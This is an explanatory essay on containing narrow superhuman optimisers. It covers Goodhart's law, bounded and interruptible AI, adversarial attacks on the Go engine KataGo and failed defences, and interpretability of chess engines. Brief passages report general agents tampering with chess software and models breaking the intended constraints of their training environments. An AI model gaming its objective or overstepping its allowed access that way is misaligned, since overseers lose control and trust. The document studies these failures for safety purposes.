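# Containing narrow superhuman optimisers in AI systems

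## What a narrow superhuman optimiser is and what it means to contain one

A narrow superhuman optimiser is a program that finds better solutions than any human in one area and has little or no ability outside it. An early example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. Neither is a superintelligence in the usual sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves that term for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, and explicitly excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo.

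Containment is any measure that keeps an optimiser's effects within the area its designers meant it for, and within acceptable limits there. Even a program with a single skill needs containing, because it is very good at raising a score, and the score rarely measures exactly what its designers want. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. They conclude that the same process produces both the superhuman discoveries and the solutions that meet a task's literal requirements but miss its purpose.

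### The terms, with a bridge as the example

Suppose an engineering firm writes a program to design a road bridge. The program generates candidate designs, runs each one through a structural simulator and keeps the design with the highest score. It is an optimiser, meaning a process that searches a set of options for ones that score highly on an objective. Here the objective is the score, which might be simulated strength minus a penalty for cost, and the evaluator is the simulator that assigns it.

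The firm wants a bridge that will carry traffic for decades, which nobody can measure before the bridge is built. The simulator's score is therefore a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want. The program's domain is the set of inputs, actions and effects it is meant to deal with. Here, these are the survey of the riverbanks, the shape and thickness of the beams, and the load on this one crossing. If the firm connects the program to software that orders steel, the program becomes a component, an optimiser inside a larger system that supplies its inputs and acts on its outputs.

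*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a widely used definition of an optimiser as a system that internally searches for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimiser, although the person who chose its design by comparing possible caps was. Planning algorithms meet the definition, and so do the learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights. The trained network may be like the bottle cap, a product of search that does no searching, or it may have learned to run its own search, with an objective that no programmer wrote. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a maze program that is rewarded for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red during training. In a maze with blue doors, the program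 might head for any red object instead. A firm with a learned component like this could check the objective it wrote down and still not know which objective determines the outputs.

Some objectives have an end point. If the firm asks for any design that passes a 40-tonne load test for under £2 million, the job is over when a design meets those conditions. An open-ended objective has no end point, and more influence on the world can always improve the score. For example, an optimiser told to "maximise the number of people who cross the river by bridge" could raise that number by designing a better bridge or by closing the ferry.

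Adding a target figure doesn't always solve this. A program that maximises the *probability* that the bridge will hold 40 tonnes can always reduce the remaining uncertainty with another sensor or layer of steel. Asking only for 95% confidence lets the program stop, though a bridge far larger than necessary would also meet that requirement.

### Measuring how hard a search selects

Optimisation strength is how selective a search is, and the usual unit is the bit. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take the result that the search reached, find the fraction of all possible results that are at least as good, and compute

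bits = log₂(1 / fraction at least as good).

A result in the top half of possible designs represents 1 bit of selection, and each further bit halves that fraction. The best of 1,024 random designs is roughly in the top 1/1,024, which is 10 bits. The best of about a million is 20 bits.

The answer depends on what counts as random. Ten bits of selection among random heaps of girders might yield something that just about reaches both banks, while ten bits among competent engineers' drafts would yield an excellent bridge. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles this with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the optimiser did nothing or took some default action. The number of bits is also no guide to how good the result is. As *How to measure optimisation power* points out, a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only a tiny bit better,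 and that would be nothing to fear. There is still no agreed definition of optimisation itself, as Dovetail's *Optimization* acknowledges. (Dovetail is a small research group that works on the mathematics of goal-directed systems.)

### Goodhart's law

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. For an optimiser, the regularity is the match between the proxy and what the designers want, and the pressure comes from the optimiser's search.

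In the bridge program, suppose each design has a true value V and the simulator adds an error E, so the score is S = V + E. Assume V and E are independent and both standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,024 standard normal draws averages about 3.25, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The winning design therefore scores about 3.25 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 on average.

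To find how much of that is real, use a result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both averages are zero it reduces to

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

The two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. The design that scored 4.6 therefore has a true value of about 2.3, and the rest of its score is simulator error. A design can rank at the top because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it, and a search that uses only S can't distinguish the two cases.

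| Designs compared | Bits of selection | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The gap is always half the winning score, so it widens when a bigger search raises that score. It widens slowly because the average maximum of n standard normal draws stays below √(2 ln n), a bound given in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Searching a million designs instead of a thousand makes the gap only about 50% larger. A less accurate simulator widens it more. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the best of 1,024 designs scores about 7.3, and its true value is about 1.5.

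In this model the firm still gains by searching more, because true value keeps rising with the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the case where goal and error are both normally distributed "benign". Many real proxies are not benign. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the team used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that an imitator ranked highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. A curve fitted to results up to n = 1,000 still held when the team extended the test to n = 60,000, or about 16 bits.

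Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors can't produce that fall. One possible cause is what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, in which a strong search reaches options unlike any on which people checked the proxy, and the proxy no longer tracks true value there. For example, the bridge simulator may be accurate for ordinary beam bridges but badly wrong about a very thin deck in a side wind. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not especially rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with no gain in true value.

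An optimiser can cause a disaster even when its objective is nearly correct. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a controller at a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (only one turns) and 0 (both turn and collide). The controller assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the collision at 1.0. One of the paper's search models multiplies the starting probability of each setting by e^(kg), where g is the controller's value for that setting and k is its optimising power. If the four settings start out equally likely, the average human value is 0.5 at k = 0. At k = 10, the chance of a collision is about 70% and the average falls to 0.26. At k = 50, a collision is almost certain.

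Cross and colleagues also prove a general version. In a finite world where people prefer some states to others but regard none as perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can bring about the worst outcome as optimising power grows without limit. The theorem shows that such objectives exist, but not how often training would produce one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) proves that if the proxy is off by at most ε for *every* option open to the search, the option with the highest score is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. This is because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. If a simulator is never wrong by more than half a unit, for instance, the design it scores highest is worth at most one unit less than the best design. But firms seldom have a bound of this kind. They know the errors on the designs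 they tested, and a search may choose a design very different from those. At the railway junction, for example, a test that skipped the collision setting would have measured an error of zero.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because they cannot tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. Designers of narrow systems have more options, since much depends on what the optimiser can do and what it can reach.

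### Narrow ability and narrow access

"Narrow" can describe what a system can do or how little of the world it can affect. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses the first sense, defining narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, without general intelligence or the ability to transfer its learning. A system can be narrow in one sense but not the other, though people often assume that the two go together.

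If the bridge program could order materials and direct construction machinery with nobody reviewing the plans, its ability would be as narrow as before, with no knowledge of money, politics or people, but it could now put up a bridge that collapses under a bus. A general AI model that can write software and hold a persuasive conversation has broad ability, but its access is narrow if it can output only a table of beam dimensions, which an engineer then checks.

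It is easy to keep a program narrow when it contains only code for bridges. It is much harder with a general system, because skill in one area often comes from machinery that serves many. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, observes that a general intelligence would not have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers could not simply set the two at different levels.

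Access is a property of the whole system. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, distinguishes the properties of a model from those of the joint system around it. Software that lets a model take actions in a loop expands what the joint system can do, while a monitor that watches the model's reasoning can reduce it. Such restrictions work only if the model lacks the skill to get around them, so a limit on access usually depends on some limit on ability.

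### Where a limit can go

Designers can intervene at several points between the search and the world. For the bridge program they would look like this:

- Actions available: the program can vary beam dimensions and materials, and has no channel for doing anything else.
- Outputs accepted: the search may propose anything, but a separate check rejects every design that breaks the building code.
- Search strength: the firm compares 1,000 designs instead of a billion, or picks at random from the better ones instead of always taking the top scorer.
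- Side effects: the score includes a charge for changes the firm didn't ask for, such as diverting the river.
- Horizon: only consequences up to some date count towards the objective, so a plan whose payoff comes later earns nothing.
- Combination of systems: one program designs, another estimates costs and a third schedules the work, with no single optimiser in charge of the whole project.

Each limit has an obvious weak point. A restriction on actions fails if a permitted action has effects nobody thought of. A check on outputs fails if it misses a bad output. Weakening the search sacrifices some of the solution quality that justified using an optimiser. A penalty for side effects requires someone to define what counts as a side effect. A short time horizon can leave out damage that occurs later. Combining harmless systems can produce a larger system that no one has examined as a whole,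 and some researchers claim that collections of narrow systems could replace general ones.

An old way to limit a system's outputs is to leave the final action to a person. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed "tool AI", which would work out the best action and display it for a human to act on, as Google Maps displays a route. Mateusz summarises three objections. Autonomous systems are more useful in many fields, so their owners have a reason to remove the human. The rule is also vague enough that people could follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Finally, a sufficiently capable system might achieve its goals better by becoming more like an agent.

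Operators can back up any of these limits with monitoring and interruption. They watch the system's effects, try to predict where they are heading, and stop the system if they look bad. This works only when signs of trouble appear early enough for operators to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. The firm can halt construction when a gauge shows a beam bending, but if the beam snaps without warning, the gauge is useless and safety depends on the design check.

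Mateusz arranges the questions that follow in a two-by-two table:

| | Bounded | Interruptible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the domain | How large can the system's effects be here? | How readily can people stop them here? |
| Outside the domain | How large can the effects be beyond it? | How readily can people stop them there? |

A system is a "Bounded AI" if the four answers are enough to infer that deploying it won't cause unacceptable damage. The answers depend on one another. The larger the possible effects, or the less anyone knows about them, the stronger the assurance must be that the system can be interrupted. People generally have less control over the outside world than over the domain, so Mateusz wants tighter bounds on effects there, and either a boundary that effects can't cross or no connection through which they could spread.

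One worked example in the post is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells. A trusted outside party, human or automated, has to approve each experiment before it runs. The assistant needs to understand the literature and design tests, but it should not be good at persuading people or at the kind of computing that would let it copy itself elsewhere.

Filling in the table requires understanding the domain, so Mateusz excludes areas where the stakes are high and knowledge is poor. The example given is the automation of AI safety research, though some of its subtasks might be suitable. There is also a class of "high-risk" domains, such as medical research, in which beneficial abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones. Mateusz offers AlphaFold as proof that useful bounded systems exist. It does support that claim, but its task is unusually easy to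 separate from everything else. Mateusz also cites the language models of early 2025, which were strong at some tasks and strangely weak at others. This evidence was already shaky when the post appeared, and Mateusz concedes that nobody knew how long the unevenness would last.

### Dovetail's hypothesis

Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* presents the hypothesis that people can build very powerful optimisers safely by limiting their domain. The idea is that if the boundary around the domain were reliable enough, the strength of the optimiser inside it might not matter. Such a system would optimise along only some of the dimensions in which the world can vary, but could be arbitrarily strong along those.

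Containing an optimiser can be compared to containing energy. The electricity in a power line could do great damage outside the wire, yet people live beside it because engineers understand the physics well enough to know that it will stay there. Dovetail hopes that a theory of optimising systems could one day support the same kind of confidence. The group also suggests that some optimisers may be domain-limited only because they are metastable, meaning that they remain in the same state for a very long time without being permanently stable.

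This is an unproven hypothesis. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* lists among the group's "bets" the underlying idea that a system's safety is largely determined by general properties of its architecture, such as a limited domain. Alex Altair, who wrote these pages, asks readers in *About this wiki* to treat their statements about optimisation as opinion. The theorems of Cross and colleagues, who also work at Dovetail, concern the damage that strong optimisation of a flawed objective can do, and do not test the domain hypothesis.

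The electrical comparison is also imperfect because an optimiser tries new routes within its available options and keeps those that raise its score, which current in a copper wire does not do. If a route across the boundary raises the score, a stronger search is more likely to find it. Dharna and colleagues report models that learned to break the intended constraints of their training environments in ways their developers had thought impossible. Insulation for an optimiser would have to block such routes even under a strong search. It would also not correct a bad objective inside the domain, which could still produce a bridge that falls down.

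## Go and chess engines: optimisers confined to a game

A Go program has nearly the insulation that Dovetail hopes for. It can search as much as its hardware allows, but it outputs only a move. The leading open-source engines follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Most of the research has studied two of these engines: KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which plays chess.

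### How an AlphaZero-style engine chooses a move

The engine contains a neural network with two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, as a first guess about which moves are worth examining. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the position on the board. People often call the heads a policy network and a value network, although in these engines they share most of their layers.

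A procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search uses both heads. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried. One round of the search is a *visit*, and it goes like this:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score (explained below). Do the same for the opponent's reply, and so on, until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
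2. Run the network on that position to get move probabilities and an estimated chance of winning.
3. Add the position to the tree.
4. Pass the estimate back along the path and update the average for each move on it.

When the visits run out, the engine plays the move that has collected the most of them. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the selection score as

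score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average estimate from earlier visits through this move, P is the policy head's probability for it, and N is its number of visits. T is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for a promising move with few visits, and shrinks as the move gets more visits.

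Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, so that √T is 10:

| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 6/71 ≈ 0.58 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 3/26 ≈ 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 1/6 ≈ 0.57 |

The search visits B next. The policy head gave A a higher probability, but the positions reached through B have had better average evaluations. If those averages hold, B will have more visits than A by the 200th visit, and the engine will play B.

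Training uses the same search. The engine plays games against itself, the policy head learns to reproduce the search's visit counts, and the value head learns to predict who won. Better guesses make the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, after its training had used more than 15,000 days of computing on a data-centre graphics processor. They estimate that its network plays like a top-100 European player without search, and that at 4,096 visits a move it is much stronger than the best humans.

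### Why the domain is closed

KataGo can only place a stone or pass, whether its search uses one visit or ten million. A stronger search helps it choose better among those options without adding new ones. Dovetail's hypothesis requires a boundary that, like this one, doesn't weaken as the optimiser behind it gets stronger.

The evaluator is also unusually good, because the rules settle who won once both players pass, and winning under the rules is what the designers wanted. The score of a finished game therefore can't miss part of its true value, as the score of a bridge design might. The value head, however, is a proxy, because it only estimates the result of an unfinished game.

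An engine maximises its probability of winning. Maximising a probability was an earlier example of a task that might never finish, but an engine's task does finish, because it can raise the probability only by making moves and the game eventually ends. Some general agents told to win at chess have interfered with the game software instead of finding better moves, so an engine is confined by having access only to the board, rather than by its goal of winning.

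All this assumes that no legal move could exploit a fault in the hardware or the scoring program. Searches in other fields have found faults of that kind.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses. During a game, this adversary could do only what any player can. The researchers could also run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but they did not use its weights directly.

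The adversary began as a random network and learned roughly as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. Its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy head, whereas an ordinary engine assumes that its opponent plays as it does. A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so the team first trained the adversary against an early version from KataGo's published training history. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions with more search.

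The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that can't avoid capture. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

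The team then hard-coded a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training against the protected KataGo, and the second adversary found something else. It also beat KataGo with the protection switched off:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
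| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo but takes too long to be practical. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The second adversary's method is the *cyclic attack*. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how KataGo misses many chances to save the group. The adversary then captures the ring, which effectively decides the game.

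For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An operator who monitored KataGo through this estimate would have little warning of a loss.

Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, although training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern because it distinguishes an exploit from a stronger engine.

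People can use the attack too. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on their team, beat KataGo in 2022 without a computer's help after studying the adversary's games. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that head start would expect to beat any human or machine. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other top engines. The trained adversary transferred poorly, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, so the humans had learned something more general than a sequence of moves.

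The earlier guarantee for proxies, which limits the loss to twice the largest error, doesn't help here. KataGo's value head is accurate on ordinary positions, but in a position with a doomed ring of stones it can give a 99% chance of winning to the side that is about to lose. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is an error of nearly 1, so the guarantee only limits the loss to nearly 2, when it can't exceed 1 anyway.

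How much KataGo's errors matter also depends on who chooses the positions. The errors did little harm until somebody ran a second optimiser to look for them, because rings seldom come up when both sides are trying to play well. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

### Three attempts at a defence

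KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it soon won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

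In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined the problem more systematically. Go should be an easy place to solve it, because the engines are far better than people, an attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, and a human who knows about the ring can easily teach a beginner to defend against it. The team tested three defences and trained new attacks against each improved engine.

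The first defence was the developers' own method, now with more than twice as much training on attack positions. For the second, the team alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat the current engine, and the engine then trained on a mixture of games against that adversary (18%) and ordinary self-play. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might use a local method to evaluate whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go engine on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits.

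| Defence | New attack | Engine's visits | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
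| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held, though some made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary of the work, reports that the modified ring's win rate against the December 2023 network falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attack on the nine-round engine nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits, but the last adversary in the series still won 42% of its games at 65,536. That adversary used about a quarter of the computing that went into the defended engine.

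The vision transformer learned the same weakness, so the weakness isn't specific to one kind of network. The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that plays only against itself may never explore the positions in which its usual play fails. Large rings also vary in size, in what lies inside them and in the fighting around them, so a few examples don't cover the rest. These differences hardly matter to a human, but what the engines learned about one ring did not carry over reliably to others.

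The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo offers the adversary two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule makes the recapture illegal. One of the network's inputs marks such moves as illegal, so the information was available to it.

Defenders have some reason for optimism. Training an engine to resist any one known attack takes little computing, and a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the space. Finding the attacks takes far more, and in the nine-round experiment they used 18 times as much computing as the defences. The hard-coded rule against early passing completely stopped the attack it targeted, because a programmer can state exactly when a pass is safe, which nobody can do for a doomed ring.

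Two events from the summer of 2026 give an idea of how unreliable strong Go engines still are. In July Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones and the engine limited to 20 seconds a move, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. In the deciding game Shin played ordinary good Go, avoiding big fights and taking solid territory. In August the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best engines by playing in a chaotic, seemingly stupid way, even after giving the engine nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) names the engine as AlphaGo, which once beat Ke 3–0, but doesn't identify any games. Ke's claim is weak evidence that current engines remain vulnerable, though it matches what Pelrine had already done.

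KataGo remained contained throughout. It made legal moves, lost some games, and affected nothing else. It was also unreliable within its domain, and no restriction on its outputs would have fixed this, since the losing moves were as legal as the winning ones. This is harmless in a game. But suppose a Go server used KataGo to decide unfinished games, awarding each one to the player with the higher estimated chance of winning. A player whose ring of stones was about to be captured could disconnect while KataGo still rated them as ahead, and be awarded the win. The engine's access would be as narrow as before, and the wrong result would come from the server's reliance on its output.

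### Reading an engine's concepts

If an engine's win estimate gives too little warning, monitors might do better by looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues began by comparing pairs of positions in which a single stone made the difference between a complete ring and one with a gap. KataGo's internal activity was much the same for both until layer 26, where a few channels differed sharply. Training against the attack changed those channels too. Monitors who already knew about rings might be able to use the channels as an alarm for them.

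*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to find chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and humans don't. As Poupart explains it, the method for finding concepts that involve planning compares positions along the line of play that the search selects with positions along lines it rejects. The researchers use a simple classifier to look for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, and that direction is a candidate concept.

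Most candidate concepts are useless, so the researchers kept only those that another AI system could learn from examples and that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then showed four of the world's top grandmasters examples of these concepts, with parts of AlphaZero's search tree as an explanation. All four solved more positions correctly after studying the examples than before.

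Four players are a small sample, but the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a superhuman optimiser. Human experts could learn at least some of what AlphaZero had learned beyond human chess. However, these players were among the best in the world, and the researchers had picked concepts that could be taught. The experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill could not be taught.

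Other attempts have been less successful. Poupart extracted features from Leela's planned lines of play and hand-picked some that seem to correspond to protecting a piece or threatening with a rook. A classifier that used all the features to tell good lines from worse ones was right in only about 58% of the cases it labelled good.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six textbook ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a chess network of grandmaster strength that uses no tree search. Their classifiers recognised the ideas with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. That may be too strong, since later layers can still contain the information in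 a form that a simple classifier misses. Either way, monitoring is difficult because familiar ideas are easiest to read in layers far from the output.

### Look-ahead with no search code

The tree search in an AlphaZero-style engine is ordinary code, so a programmer can read it, limit how many positions it searches, or delete it. Without the search, Leela is a policy network that turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass. This network still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead by itself.

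Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They took puzzles with one winning line and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker network could not. Below, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the team could test which squares matter. They ran it once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. If the correct first move became much less likely, that square held information the network needed. Three results came out of this and related tests:

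- The square where the *third* move lands was unusually important, although no piece had gone there yet. Interfering with it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious role, even the most influential one in each puzzle had a much smaller effect.
- One attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero cut the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. It was one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind.
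- A simple classifier could read the best third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

The second test is the most persuasive because it showed that removing one link changed the output, whereas a classifier can pick up information that a network stores but never uses. Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

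*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines. The fifth move also influences Leela's choice, and the seventh has a faint influence and seems to be near the limit. Cruz also tested positions with two good lines of play. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, as you would expect if it had been considering both. But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified is important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and matters much less in several other kinds of puzzle.

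Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches among options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. Leela's policy network meets at least part of this definition. The evidence that it searches is good, because it represents future moves and appears to consider alternatives, and both affect what it plays. Researchers in this line of work have not found an internal score that it uses to compare those alternatives. Nobody programmed this behaviour into the network, and it probably arose because the network was trained to reproduce the results of a search.

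So a network can contain an optimiser that does not appear in the code. A limit on outputs still holds, because Leela can only return a legal move however it chooses one. A limit on search strength is less secure, because Leela still plans when reduced to a single visit. If a learned search had its own objective, like the maze program that heads for red objects, reading the source code would not reveal that either.

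Identifying the algorithm a network has learned is not enough to predict what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took Leela's internal state after each of its 15 layers and fed it directly to the output, to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the last. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, which the final layers tend to replace with a quiet, safe move.

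The look-ahead was working in these positions. The tests of Jenner and colleagues gave broadly the same results here as on solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, Leela's value head also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the correct move, so they shifted the activity in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

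A faulty objective did not cause these failures. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits. Training would have rewarded the correct move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. Playing safe works in most games, and the network also did it in positions where playing safe loses.

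This makes an engine harder to audit, whether by inspecting its internals or by testing its outputs. An inspector who found the winning move in Leela's look-ahead would predict that Leela plays it, and in a forgotten puzzle that would be wrong. An inspector who only tested the outputs would conclude that Leela can't solve the puzzle, although a small change to one layer is often enough to make it do so. Restoring the tree search also recovers most of these solutions, given enough visits, because the search tries the sacrifice and the value head rates the resulting position highly.

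## Evolved circuits and programs: searches that exploited the test

In chess and Go, a move has only the effects that the rules give it. An optimiser that configures electronic hardware may also have a fixed list of actions, but their effects depend on physics that designers rarely consider in full. The best-known examples come from evolutionary search, which scores a population of designs and produces the next generation by copying the better ones with random changes.

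### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used this method to make a chip distinguish two tones. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections are set by software. The search set the 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz square wave and a different one for a 10 kHz square wave.

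This would have been easy with a clock or a timing capacitor, but the circuit had neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer. Many people expected the experiment to fail.

To score a circuit, the equipment loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

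fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit did well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the search failed without them. The equipment measured the two square waves slightly differently, so with both constants set to 1, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a little credit, and the search got stuck there. Thompson chose values that gave this useless circuit a score of zero.

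The population was 50 circuits. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 circuits in that generation came from recombining and mutating higher-ranked parents, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The run took two to three weeks and lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests at five seconds each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 1,400, the best one gave a mostly high output for one tone and a mostly low output for the other, with waveforms that would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

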